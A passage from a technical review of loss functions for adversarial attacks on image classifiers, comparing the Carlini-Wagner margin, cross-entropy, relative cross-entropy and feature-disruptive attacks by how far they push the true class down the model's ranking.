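| Minus cross-entropy for the true class, $\log p_y$ | 0.0000008 | 0.5 | about 885,000 | about 442,000 |

With the margin, the push is constant, and $c = 28$ just matches the pull at the boundary. With $\log p_y$, the search gets stuck near $d = 1$ unless $c$ is at least 885,000, because the pull there is 2 and the slope is only about two millionths. Once past that point, the search continues until $d$ is enormous. The disadvantage of $\log p_y$ is far smaller in practice than in this example, because real images reach the limits on pixel values long before then and Carlini and Wagner's optimiser, Adam, rescales its steps.

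The second and third rows both involve cross-entropy, but only the third behaves as Carlini and Wagner describe, so the label in their $f_1$ matters. The published $f_1$ is $1 + \log p_t$, where $t$ is the target, and minimising it would make the target less likely. The first version of *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, from August 2016, set up the comparison for untargeted attacks and has $1 + \log p_y$, where $y$ is the true class. Minimising this raises the cross-entropy for the true class, as an untargeted attack should. The revision seems to have changed the label without changing the sign.

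The measured gradients fit the earlier formula, because the cross-entropy gradient grows during an attack on the true class and shrinks during an attack towards a target. But $\log p_y$ alone can't have produced the published results, because it contains no target, and attacks using $f_1$ reached even the hardest target every time. It is unclear which function Carlini and Wagner ran for that row.

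The formula for $f_5$ also contains an error. Since $p_t$ is at most 1, $2p_t - 2$ is never positive, so its logarithm is undefined. The first version has $-\log(2 - 2p_y)$, and its natural counterpart for a target is $-\log(2p_t)$, which is the usual targeted cross-entropy, $-\log p_t$, minus a constant. If the experiments used this loss, targeted cross-entropy did nearly as well as the margin, with 2% to 6% more distortion in the table above.

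The first version gives a different reason for cross-entropy's poor results, which also applies to the true class. After the label has changed, $\log p_y$ can keep falling without limit, so the attack keeps moving farther from the original input to lower it and finds "very strong, but very distant" examples. Both problems appear in the one-line search. First the tiny slope forces a large $c$, and then the search keeps going because $\log p_y$ has no lower limit.

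Neither explanation applies directly to PGD, which has no distance term to balance and, in its sign-based form, ignores the size of the gradient. The experiment provides evidence about minimum-norm attacks, so ranking losses for fixed-budget attacks requires separate tests. A later comparison on ImageNet, *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020), finds that cross-entropy makes optimisation faster but constrains the space the attack can search.

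### The gradient of the margin

In an untargeted fixed-budget attack, the attacker maximises the largest pairwise margin:

$$L_{CW} = \max_{k \ne y} z_k - z_y = \max_{k \ne y} m_k$$

Let $j$ be the rival with the highest logit. As long as $j$ keeps that position, the loss is simply $z_j - z_y$, and differentiating gives

$$w_j = 1, \qquad w_y = -1, \qquad w_k = 0 \;\text{ for all other classes}$$

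so that $\nabla_x L_{CW} = \nabla_x m_j$. These weights don't depend on how confident the network is, which explains why the margin loss exposed the Atzmon network after cross-entropy had stalled on it.

The drawback is that the loss gives no weight to any other rival, however close behind. The other rivals' logits still change, and one of them may become the strongest. In the earlier husky photograph, malamute is one logit behind husky and wolf is three behind. Suppose, as an invented example, that only two pixels matter. Raising either pixel by one unit adds 0.5 to malamute's margin. For wolf's margin, raising the first pixel by one unit adds 6, and raising the second subtracts 1.5. Each step changes both pixels by 0.2.

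| | Malamute's margin | Wolf's margin | Class that gets the next push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −1.0 | −3.0 | Malamute |
| Step 1 | −0.8 | −2.1 | Malamute |
| Step 2 | −0.6 | −1.2 | Malamute |
| Step 3 | −0.4 | −0.3 | Wolf |
| Step 4 | −0.4 | 1.2 | Wolf |

The first three steps raise both pixels because that raises malamute the most, but wolf rises faster and takes the lead after step 3. The weight of +1 then moves from malamute to wolf, and the attack begins to lower the second pixel. The loss changes continuously when the strongest rival changes, but its gradient can change direction abruptly. Malamute gets no further push and stays below husky.

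Cross-entropy would have changed direction one step earlier. After step 2, it puts 35% of its push on wolf, enough to make lowering the second pixel worthwhile, and wolf passes husky at step 3. Here, spreading the push helps the attack find the easier route. With other numbers, it would waste part of the budget on a rival class that never gets close.

If the logits respond linearly to the pixels and no pixel reaches its limit, the untargeted attack never switches back. Wolf overtook malamute on steps that were best for malamute, so its lead grows even faster when the steps are best for wolf. The attack therefore tends to settle on a rival early, and its later steps widen that rival's lead.

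A targeted attack instead has to bring the target above every other class. It minimises $\max_{i \ne t} z_i - z_t$, which pushes down whichever other class is currently highest. If the target is teapot, the first steps push husky down relative to teapot. Malamute may then become the highest non-target class, so the attack pushes it down instead, and husky may become the highest again. The attack can alternate between the two for many steps while teapot gains on both.

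### The cut-off and the confidence parameter

Researchers use the name "Carlini-Wagner loss", or "CW", for two versions that leave an image in very different places. The original, which Carlini and Wagner minimise together with the distance, has a cut-off:

$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \ne t} z_i - z_t, \; -\kappa\right)$$

The confidence parameter $\kappa$ is the lead, in logits, that the attacker wants the target class to have over every other class. Until the target reaches that lead, the gradient of $f$ with respect to the logits keeps its full size. Beyond it, $f$ stays at $-\kappa$ and its gradient is zero, so only the distance term acts, drawing the image back towards the original until the lead shrinks to about $\kappa$. Carlini and Wagner set $\kappa$ to 0 for their main attacks, so their final images lie almost exactly on the decision boundary. An untargeted attack can use the same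 cut-off by minimising $\max(-L_{CW}, -\kappa)$.

The version used in PGD has no cut-off, so the attack keeps widening the gap between the winning class and the true class until its iterations run out. A cut-off would only halt the attack with part of the budget unused, because PGD has no distance term to minimize once the margin loss stops changing. On the husky photograph, the original loss with $\kappa = 0$ might stop with malamute and husky tied at 4.5, while the PGD version might continue until malamute leads by 20. Neither version rewards pushing a second class above husky, so the true class can stay high in the ranking in both cases.

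Raising $\kappa$ was an early way to control how strongly an attack fools the network, as opposed to whether it does. At $\kappa = 20$, the target's logit must exceed every other class's by at least 20, so each other class has at most about one 485-millionth of the target's probability. But $\kappa$ controls only the gap between the target and the next-highest class. The other classes can be in any order, and the true class may well be second.

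### Defensive distillation and high-confidence examples

Carlini and Wagner tested their new attacks mainly on defensive distillation, the defence whose enlarged logits had left earlier attacks without a gradient. Its inventors had tested it against the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which picks a few pixels at a time and changes them drastically. On MNIST, JSMA's success rate fell from 91% at a temperature of 1 to 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100.

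Defensive distillation had already failed against a modified attack. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the absolute values of the logits summed to 482 on average in an MNIST network trained at a temperature of 100, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network. They modified JSMA to divide the logits by 100 before computing probabilities. The modified attack reached its target on 96.4% of images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded on 86% of images against the ordinary network, so distillation had added no protection.

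The margin loss didn't need this correction because it doesn't use softmax. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, attacks using it reached their targets every time on distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, whether they minimised the number of changed pixels, the $L_2$ distance or the largest change to any pixel. Distillation did increase the average $L_2$ distance to the adversarial examples found for random targets, from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner conclude that the defence added "almost no value". That is fair for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the distance nearly doubled, though it remained very small.

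They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate fell quickly as the temperature rose, as the inventors of the defence had found. The distance that the margin-based $L_2$ attack needed was almost uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05). Raising the temperature therefore made JSMA fail without moving the adversarial examples further from the original inputs.

Vanishing gradients don't fully explain why FGSM fails on these networks. It kept failing even after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by the temperature, and the published paper doesn't explain why. The first version of the paper reports that FGSM's direction often performed 10 standard deviations better than a random direction on ordinary networks, but only one standard deviation better on a distilled network. The gradient at the original image may therefore be a poor guide to where a single large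 step will end up.

Carlini and Wagner also used the confidence parameter $\kappa$ to break the defence a second way, without the distilled network's gradients. They hypothesised that an image which fools one network by a wide margin is more likely to fool another. They first trained two ordinary MNIST networks, each on half the training data, computed adversarial examples on one with $\kappa$ between 0 and 40, and tested them on the other. The share that transferred rose roughly linearly with $\kappa$ and levelled off near 100% at $\kappa = 20$.

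They then repeated the test with a victim trained by defensive distillation at a temperature of 100. The examples still transferred, but the success rate reached 100% only at $\kappa = 40$. Distillation evidently made transfer harder without preventing it. The distilled network's larger logits don't explain the difference, because $\kappa$ measures a lead on the undefended surrogate. Carlini and Wagner recommended that the designers of any new defence, including one that blocks gradients completely, construct high-confidence examples on an undefended network and show that they fail to transfer to the defended one.

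The experiment doesn't isolate confidence as the cause. A larger lead on the surrogate generally requires a larger change to the image, and the attack minimises distance without capping it. The examples at $\kappa = 40$ were therefore probably further from the originals than those at $\kappa = 0$. Larger changes could help an attack transfer regardless of the loss used. Separating the two effects would require examples whose changes are equal in size and that differ only in how strongly they fool the surrogate.

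## How far standard attacks lower the true class

Researchers usually judge an attack by its fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes. Two studies from the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru also examined where the original label ranks among the model's predictions after an attack. Both found that this rank can differ widely between attacks that change nearly every label.

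### Old and new ranks

Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, call the label predicted before an attack the old label and the label predicted afterwards the new label. They record two numbers for each image:

- Old Label New Rank (OLNR) is the old label's place in the ranking after the attack.
- New Label Old Rank (NLOR) is the place that the new label held before the attack.

If the network classified the clean image correctly, the old label is the true class, and OLNR is the true-class rank. In the husky example, malamute ranked second on the clean image and first in outputs A and B, so NLOR is 2 for both. OLNR is 2 for A and 5 for B.

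Ganeshan and colleagues average both numbers over only the images on which the attack fooled the model. Individual images can also differ widely from the average. A mean OLNR of 30 could come from 97% of images with the old label in second place and 3% with it near the bottom. For comparison, ranking ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random would put the old label at about 500 on average.

### Three losses with the same budget

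Ganeshan and colleagues ran PGD with three losses on an ImageNet-compatible set of 5,000 images from a 2017 competition. One attack raised the cross-entropy of the old label, and another raised the Carlini-Wagner margin. The third, a targeted attack, lowered the cross-entropy of the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. Each attack took five steps of 1/255 within a budget of 4/255. The table gives the mean OLNR, with the mean NLOR in brackets. The last column shows their own attack, FDA, which is described below.

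| | Cross-entropy | Carlini-Wagner margin | Least likely class | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 308 (57) | 29 (6) | 218 (540) | 455 (433) |
| ResNet-152 | 247 (21) | 22 (5) | 90 (594) | 380 (413) |
| Inception-V3 | 525 (62) | 64 (22) | 92 (599) | 669 (550) |
| Inception-ResNet-V2 | 314 (75) | 44 (45) | 67 (314) | 488 (493) |
| PNASNet | 336 (124) | 71 (59) | 119 (319) | 512 (474) |

The mean OLNR under cross-entropy was 5 to 11 times that under the margin loss. This difference does not appear in the fooling rates, which were between 92% and 99.9% for both attacks and differed by at most 0.4 percentage points on any network.

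The least-likely-class attack raised new labels from far down the ranking but lowered the old label less than cross-entropy did. It also fooled fewer images, between 74% and 94%. Five small steps were often too few to make the target the top label. With 20 steps and a budget of 16/255, the mean NLOR was at least 983, so the attack must have reached its target on nearly every image, and the mean OLNR rose to between 358 and 645.

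If the attack with the margin loss stopped at the decision boundary instead of using its whole budget, that would explain its low OLNR. The objective printed in *FDA* is $\max(L_{CW}, 0)$. This function is flat while the network still classifies the image correctly, so an attack that started from the clean image and tried to maximise it would never move. If the sign of $L_{CW}$ were reversed, the attack would stop as soon as the label changed.

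Results in *Supplementary for FDA* (Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu, 2019) suggest that the margin attack kept running after it had fooled the network, yet left the old label much nearer the top of the ranking than cross-entropy did. On VGG-16, the margin attack fooled 99.9% of images within five steps. When it was allowed ten steps of the same size and a budget of 8/255, the old label's mean rank after the attack (OLNR) went from 29 to 90. If the attack had stopped once it succeeded, that number would have barely changed, unless the attack began from a random point. At 16/255 and 20 steps, the mean OLNR was 74 for the margin attack and 466 for cross-entropy.

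The weights on the logits don't fully explain such a large gap, because the two losses push in almost the same direction once one rival dominates. The difference must therefore arise earlier, while cross-entropy still spreads its push over many classes, or on images where no single rival dominates. Ganeshan and colleagues did not publish the logits at each step, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

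They did test a variant that points to the choice of rival. They modified the margin attack to raise the least likely class instead of the strongest rival, though they don't give the formula. At 8/255 and ten steps, this changed the mean OLNR as follows:

| | Margin, strongest rival | Margin, least likely class | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 90 | 455 | 453 |
| ResNet-152 | 85 | 421 | 427 |
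| Inception-V3 | 134 | 699 | 671 |
| Inception-ResNet-V2 | 105 | 688 | 605 |
| PNASNet | 151 | 663 | 571 |

A margin loss can thus push the old label as low as cross-entropy does. The choice of rival class probably matters because some classes share more visual features than others. Husky and malamute share most of theirs, and these shared features add about equally to both logits. An attack that raises malamute's logit relative to husky's therefore leaves them alone, and husky stays ahead of unrelated classes such as teapot and airliner. If the rival is airliner, the attack gains by destroying everything dog-like in the image. On VGG-16, the new label's mean rank before the attack was only 92 under this variant, so the least likely class can't often have won. The attack seems to have worked mainly by pushing down the old label.

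On CIFAR-10 the order reverses, and the margin loss pushes the true class further down than cross-entropy does. On an undefended network with a budget of 8/255, the mean OLNR was 3.1 for cross-entropy and 7.0 for the margin loss, out of ten classes. The margin loss also lowered the true class more on two defended networks, and on all three networks when the budget was doubled. Part of the reason may be that cross-entropy fooled the undefended network on only 62% of images, compared with 100% for the margin loss. Such a low rate on an undefended network suggests the vanishing gradients described earlier. It also means that the averages cover different sets of images, but that alone doesn't explain why the true class stayed so high when cross-entropy did succeed. Cross-entropy's advantage in lowering the true class was found on ImageNet networks and may not hold when there are few classes.

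### Survival after filtering and compression

Ganeshan and colleagues also passed attacked images through eight defences that alter the input, such as blurring and JPEG compression, before Inception-ResNet-V2 classified them. The budget was 16/255, with ten steps. These are the fooling rates for four of the defences:

| | Cross-entropy | Carlini-Wagner margin | Least likely class | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
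| Gaussian filter | 82% | 37% | 69% | 93% |
| JPEG compression | 80% | 32% | 67% | 96% |
| Median filter | 50% | 23% | 38% | 71% |
| Random resizing and padding | 82% | 43% | 68% | 98% |

Without a defence, cross-entropy and the margin loss each fooled this network on 99.3% of images, even at half the budget. The four attacks ranked in the same order under all eight defences, and that order matched their ranking by mean OLNR on the undefended network. This fits the idea that a true class pushed further down is harder to restore, but it doesn't establish the cause, because the attacks probably also differed in how far the new label led the old one.

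### Disrupting features instead of scores

Ganeshan and colleagues argue that attacks on the class scores leave much of the original image's content intact inside the network. Their alternative, the feature disruptive attack (FDA), ignores the scores. Each layer of an image network computes many numbers, called activations, at each position in the image. FDA assumes that activations above the average for their position on the clean image support the current prediction, and that those below it don't. It then maximises

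$$\sum_i \left( \log \|a_i^{-}(x+\delta)\|_2 - \log \|a_i^{+}(x+\delta)\|_2 \right)$$

where $a_i^{+}$ are the above-average activations in layer $i$ and $a_i^{-}$ the below-average ones. The attack therefore weakens whatever was strong and strengthens whatever was weak, at every layer.

FDA produced the highest mean OLNR on all five networks at 4/255. On VGG-16, at 16/255 with 20 steps, it reached 926 out of 1,000, far higher than a random shuffle would give. But cross-entropy produced a higher mean OLNR than FDA, 302 compared with 241, against a ResNet-50 trained with a defence called adversarial logit pairing, at 16/255 with ten steps. The margin loss had the highest fooling rate on that network, 98.3%, but a mean OLNR of only 15.

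One of several tests for retained content is feature inversion, which takes the activations at one layer and searches for an image that would produce them. Inversions from ordinary adversarial images looked much like those from the clean images, while inversions from FDA's images had lost the original object. These comparisons were judged by eye on a few pictures.

One test measured the cosine distance between the clean and attacked images' features in the last layer before the logits. A distance of 0 means the features' direction didn't change. On ResNet-152, the distance was 0.37 for the margin loss, 0.49 for cross-entropy, 0.60 for the least-likely-class attack and 0.81 for FDA. The margin loss changed these features least and left the old label at a higher rank than the other attacks did. But the least-likely-class attack changed them more than cross-entropy did and lowered the old label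 less, so the size of the change doesn't determine the old label's rank.

The most direct evidence comes from image captioning. Ganeshan and colleagues attacked Inception-V3 and gave the images to Show-and-Tell, a captioning system built on a further-trained copy of that network. CIDEr, a score for how well captions match human ones, was 103 on clean images. It fell to 48 with cross-entropy, 47 with the least-likely-class loss and 4.9 with FDA, while pure noise scored 2.8. Some of the caption quality may have survived because the attack no longer fitted the further-trained network. When they attacked the captioning system with full access to it, cross-entropy lowered the score from 95 to 32, which still left a good deal of usable content, and FDA lowered it to 4.1.

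### Fooling rate at rank K

Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, count how many images an attack pushes past a given place. Fooling rate at rank $K$, or FR@K, is the share of images on which the original label is no longer among the first $K$:

$$\text{FR@K} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\, r_i > K \,\right]$$

Here $r_i$ is the original label's rank after the attack on image $i$, and the bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. FR@1 is the ordinary fooling rate. Since Mopuri and colleagues used only correctly classified images, FR@K is the top-$k$ success rate of an untargeted attack. Unlike a mean OLNR, it counts failures and isn't dominated by a few extreme ranks.

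They tested seven attacks on four networks, using 10,000 ImageNet validation images and values of $K$ from 1 to 100, and summarised each curve by the area under it. A larger area means the attack more often pushed the original label far down.

| | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| I-FGSM, least likely class | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
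| FGSM | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| GD-UAP | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| UAP | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| DeepFool | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

UAP and GD-UAP are universal attacks, which add one fixed pattern to every image. DeepFool estimates the nearest decision boundary and moves the image across it. On the 10,000 images, DeepFool never pushed the original label below third place, and it almost always just swapped the top two labels.

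Mopuri and colleagues take PGD's larger areas as a sign of its superiority, but their comparison mixes the effect of the loss with that of the stopping rule. PGD, FGSM and the other fixed-budget attacks could change each pixel by up to 10/255, and PGD kept raising its loss after the label had changed. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack are minimum-norm attacks, so they stop near the decision boundary and leave the true class ranked near the top.

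Other rows of the table suggest that the stopping rule matters more than the loss here. DeepFool doesn't use the Carlini-Wagner loss, but its areas are the same as Carlini-Wagner's. FGSM and PGD both raise cross-entropy within the same budget, but their areas on ResNet-152 are 0.19 and 0.71, so the loss alone doesn't determine the result. Mopuri and colleagues say they chose a Carlini-Wagner variant whose average change was comparable in size to the other attacks', but they don't give the sizes. A comparable size wouldn't remove the problem, because the attack would still end near the boundary.

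Their supplement describes a stronger Carlini-Wagner attack on GoogLeNet that uses the same loss and differs only in its higher learning rate, which sets the size of the optimiser's steps. FR@K and the two measures of how different the new label was all rose with the learning rate, but above 0.1 the images became visibly distorted. Larger steps probably carried the images further past the boundary. If so, the very low areas in the main comparison partly reflect the search settings and aren't evidence about the loss alone.

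Ganeshan and colleagues' comparison is the better test because PGD ran with the same step size, number of steps and budget for every loss. On ImageNet, the margin loss still left the old label much higher, but its average rank was typically around 20th to 70th, not second. Zhang and colleagues later made another equal-budget comparison using interest class rank. Running each loss twice, once until the first success and once through the whole budget, would completely separate the effect of the loss from the effect of when the attack stops.

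*Foolbox* (2017), a library of attacks, lets the user choose the stopping rule separately from the loss. The user can define success as any wrong label, as the true class leaving the top $k$, or as its probability falling below a threshold, although some attacks work only with particular definitions. A minimum-norm search that used the top-$k$ definition would normally stop when the true class had just left the top $k$, whichever loss it used.

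How far the true class falls also depends on whether the attack is targeted. *Evaluation of Neural Networks Defenses and Attacks using NDCG and Reciprocal Rank* (Brama, Dery and Grinshpoun, 2022) compared successful attacks on VGG-19, using about 550 images for each attack. Untargeted attacks, including Carlini-Wagner, mostly reordered the first one or two labels, while targeted attacks, including a Carlini-Wagner version, changed rankings throughout the top ten. In one example, FGSM changed the top label from "toy poodle" to "miniature poodle" and left "toy poodle" second, at 43%. The targeted Carlini-Wagner attack made "snowmobile" the top label and moved "toy poodle" down to eleventh.

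### The meaning of the new label

An attack can push the true class far down the model's ranking even when the new label was already ranked fairly high. On ResNet-152, cross-entropy lowered the true class to 247th place on average, but the new label had started around 21st. With the least-likely-class loss, the new label had started in 594th place, while the true class fell only to 90th.

Neither rank measures how much the two labels differ in meaning, so Mopuri and colleagues count a change of label as semantic damage only if the labels are far enough apart in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of concepts. They also measure the visual similarity of the two classes by comparing their weights in the network's last layer. In one example, DeepFool made the network confuse brain coral with jackfruit. The two are far apart in WordNet but look alike, and the network had ranked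 the new label second before the attack.

Universal attacks caused more semantic damage than attacks tailored to each image, although PGD, one of the tailored attacks, lowered the original label further. A universal pattern tends to push many images towards the same few labels. On GoogLeNet, UAP sent 50,000 images to only 17% of the classes.

Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, studied the new labels of 289,244 adversarial images that fooled a network other than the one used to make them. For 71% of the images, the new label had been among the top five predictions for the clean image. Of the dog images, 85% were misclassified as another breed, though dogs make up 130 of the 1,000 classes. The pattern was similar for PGD with cross-entropy and for the Carlini-Wagner attack. Both attacks stopped once an image succeeded, so this comparison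 comes closer to holding the stopping rule fixed, but it covers the new label and not the rank of the true class.

A later paper, *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025), builds such distances into the test. It weights the threat posed by a change to an image by the WordNet distance between classes, so a network that confuses an English foxhound with a fire truck should have a lower robust accuracy than one that confuses it with an Irish wolfhound.

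Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025), in *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, use a score called the Dissimilarity Metric. For each true class, they rank the other classes from most to least similar, using the weights in the attacked network's last layer. The score is the new label's rank, scaled so that 0 means a correct prediction and 1 means the most dissimilar class. On ImageNet, the most similar wrong class scores about 0.001.

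The experiments used five targeted attacks on three networks. Each target was the class closest in meaning to the true one or the furthest from it, as measured by WordNet or one of three language-based models. Average scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.22 for close targets and from 0.29 to 0.31 for distant ones. These averages reflect both distance in meaning and success rate, because an image that keeps its correct label scores 0. PGD reached at least 99% of both close and distant targets, but the Carlini-Wagner attack reached between 1% and 24% of the distant ones.

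No combination of attack and network averaged a score above 0.57, even though PGD hit nearly all its distant targets. The class furthest in meaning from the true one is thus often only about halfway down the network's own similarity ranking. The score also depends only on the true label and the new one, so it is the same whether the true class fell to second place or to last.

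## Relative cross-entropy and the rank of the true class

Two attacks can fool a network equally often and still leave the true class at very different ranks. Zhang and colleagues offered an explanation in 2022. They argue that cross-entropy and the Carlini-Wagner margin loss push an image towards wrong classes that already score highly, which changes the predicted label quickly but does less to separate the image from its true class. They proposed a relative cross-entropy loss (RCE) that pushes every wrong class up equally.

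They measure strength by the interest class rank, which in an untargeted attack is the rank of the true class. The largest possible rank on ImageNet is 1,000.

### The formula and its gradient

RCE is the cross-entropy for the true class minus the average cross-entropy over all $K$ classes:

$$L_{RCE} = L_{CE}(y) - \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} L_{CE}(k)$$

Here $L_{CE}(k) = -\log p_k$ is what the cross-entropy would be if $k$ were the correct label. Written in logits, it is $-z_k + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The logarithm is the same for every class, so it cancels:

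$$L_{RCE} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k - z_y = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k \ne y} m_k$$

RCE is therefore the average logit minus the true class's logit. This equals the mean pairwise margin if the average includes the true class's margin over itself, which is zero. Averaging over only the $K-1$ rivals would multiply the loss by a constant, which does not change sign-based steps.

The weights on the logits are

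$$w_y = \frac{1}{K} - 1, \qquad w_k = \frac{1}{K} \quad (k \ne y)$$

or $1/K$ for every class minus the one-hot vector of the true class. They stay the same throughout the attack, however confident the network is and whichever class leads. The exponentials have cancelled, so these weights can't vanish as those of cross-entropy can.

With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, RCE gives the true class's logit a weight of −0.999 and every other logit a weight of 0.001, so the attack is aimed almost entirely at lowering the true class's logit. Once the predicted label has changed, cross-entropy pushes the true class down just as hard, but it also pushes the newly predicted class up with a weight close to 1.

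That second push may explain much of the difference in rank. Once malamute has overtaken husky, a cross-entropy attack gains little by removing the features that both breeds share. Under RCE, malamute's logit counts for only a thousandth of the total, so removing those features helps the attack by lowering husky's logit.

### Three summaries of the same margins

All three losses depend only on the pairwise margins, but they combine them differently:

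| | Loss | Weight on rival $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner margin | $\max_{k \ne y} m_k$ | 1 for the highest rival, 0 for the rest |
| Cross-entropy | $\log\big(1 + \sum_{k \ne y} e^{m_k}\big)$ | $p_k$ |
| RCE | $\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k \ne y} m_k$ | $1/K$ |

On the husky photograph from the first section, they take these values:

| | Clean image | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner margin | −1 | 5 | 5 |
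| Cross-entropy | 0.35 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| RCE | −5 | −3 | 3 |
| True-class rank | 1 | 2 | 5 |

RCE separates output A, where only malamute outranks husky, from output B, where all four rivals do. But it doesn't measure rank either. If malamute's logit alone rose from 8 to 38 in output A, RCE would also be 3, with husky still in second place. This is because RCE depends on the sum of the margins rather than on how many are positive, which determines the true-class rank, so one huge margin can outweigh many negative ones. A positive RCE guarantees only that at least one rival outranks the true class.

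Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that RCE doesn't maximise the rank directly. They present this as an advantage, because a loss that isn't built around one metric is less likely to do well only on that metric.

### How temperature links the losses

Dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ divides every margin by $T$. Multiplying the resulting cross-entropy by $T$ and subtracting a constant leaves sign-based steps unchanged and gives

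$$T \log\left( \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{m_k / T} \right)$$

where $m_y = 0$. As $T$ grows, this approaches the mean of the margins, which is RCE. As $T$ shrinks towards zero, it approaches the largest margin, or zero if no margin is positive. While the network still classifies the image correctly, the limit is therefore flat, but the direction of the gradient still approaches that of the Carlini-Wagner loss, because nearly all of the upward push goes to the highest rival. Ordinary cross-entropy, with $T = 1$, lies in between.

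Zhang and colleagues prove both limits for the weights on the logits. In *Fuzziness-tuned*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) derive the high-temperature limit for the signs of the pixel gradients. They also show that temperature never changes the balance between pushing the true class down and pushing the others up. The weights always sum to zero, so the true class accounts for half of their total absolute value at any temperature. Temperature only changes how the remaining half is divided among the other classes.

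### A worked example with three classes

To compare the losses, Zhang and colleagues imagine an attacker who can change the logits directly. Their example has a true class, A, and two other classes, B and C. The logits of A, B and C are 1, 0.2 and −1.2, which give probabilities of 64%, 29% and 7%. B's logit is 0.8 below A's, and C's is 2.2 below.

Zhang and colleagues give the direction in which each loss moves the logits, but no distances. The distances in this table are an original calculation from their numbers. Each is the length of the path through three-dimensional logit space.

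| | Direction for A, B and C | Distance until B ties with A | Distance until A ties for last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner margin | (−1, 1, 0) | 0.57 | 3.11 |
| Cross-entropy | starts at (−0.36, 0.29, 0.07) | 0.57 | 2.65 |
| RCE | (−0.67, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.65 | 1.80 |

Under the margin loss, each unit of distance raises B's margin over A by $\sqrt{2}$, so B catches up with A after a distance of $0.8/\sqrt{2} = 0.57$. C's logit doesn't move, so its margin grows only as A's logit falls, at $1/\sqrt{2}$ per unit, and C catches up after $2.2\sqrt{2} = 3.11$. RCE raises both margins by $3/\sqrt{6}$, or about 1.22, per unit, so B catches up after 0.65 and C after 1.80. RCE needs 15% more distance than the margin loss to change the label, but 42% less to put A last.

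The direction of cross-entropy changes, so its distances assume very small steps. Its starting direction is 11 degrees away from that of the margin loss and 19 degrees away from that of RCE. As B pulls ahead, B's share of the push grows and the path bends towards the margin loss. If cross-entropy had kept its starting direction, A would have tied for last at a distance of 2.38 instead of 2.65.

As the number of classes grows, RCE becomes slower than the margin loss at changing the label, and its advantage in reaching last place shrinks. For 1,000 classes, the same calculation gives RCE a 41% longer path to the first boundary than the margin loss and a 29% shorter path to last place. So if logits moved freely, the margin loss would also put the true class last, with about 41% more movement than RCE needs. A very large gap in rank between the two losses on a real network would therefore have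 to come partly from how that network's logits depend on the pixels.

RCE also doesn't take the shortest route to last place, even in this example. Lowering A and raising C by equal amounts brings both to −0.1 after a distance of 1.56, with B still above them at 0.2. This direction raises the smallest margin, which decides whether the true class comes last. RCE's direction instead lowers A's own logit as fast as possible per unit of distance while keeping the sum of the logits fixed.

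### Results on undefended ImageNet networks

Zhang and colleagues ran I-FGSM on ResNet50, a standard image network, using 1,000 ImageNet-like images from a 2017 competition. The attacks took 20 steps of 4/255 within a budget of 16/255. For comparison, they included cross-entropy aimed at the least likely class, as well as FDA, Ganeshan and colleagues' attack on internal features.

| | Top-1 success | Mean true-class rank | Mean rank of the new label before the attack |
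|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner margin | 100% | 391 | 21 |
| Cross-entropy | 100% | 753 | 160 |
| RCE | 100% | 1,000 | 571 |
| Least likely class | 99.2% | 491 | 889 |
| FDA | 100% | 620 | 517 |

Top-1 success doesn't distinguish the first three losses, but the rank of the true class differs widely among them. The mean rank for RCE is 1,000.00, so the true class must have come last on practically every image.

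The last column supports Zhang and colleagues' explanation. Before the attack, the new label ranked about 21st on average under the margin loss, about 160th under cross-entropy, and 571st under RCE, which is not far from the 500 that a random choice would give. The standard losses tend to move the prediction to a class that already ranked near the top, while RCE does not.

The attack on the least likely class raised labels from near the bottom of the ranking, but it lowered the true class less than cross-entropy did. In the three-class example, aiming at C gives starting weights of −0.64, −0.29 and 0.93, so part of the effort goes into pushing B down. Zhang and colleagues also aimed RCE at the least likely class. The new label then rose from 996th place on average, but the true class fell only to 687th. Requiring a particular class to rank first evidently limits how far the true class falls.

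The order of the three main losses held in every other white-box test on ImageNet. The table gives the mean true-class rank.

| | Carlini-Wagner margin | Cross-entropy | RCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, budget 4/255 | 277 | 629 | 1,000 |
| ResNet50, with momentum, random resizing and gradient smoothing | 427 | 807 | 999.9 |
| DenseNet121 | 637 | 852 | 1,000 |
| ResNet50, brightness doubled after the attack | 216 | 489 | 898 |
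| ResNet50, contrast doubled after the attack | 185 | 460 | 877 |
| ResNet50, random noise added after the attack | 33 | 71 | 201 |

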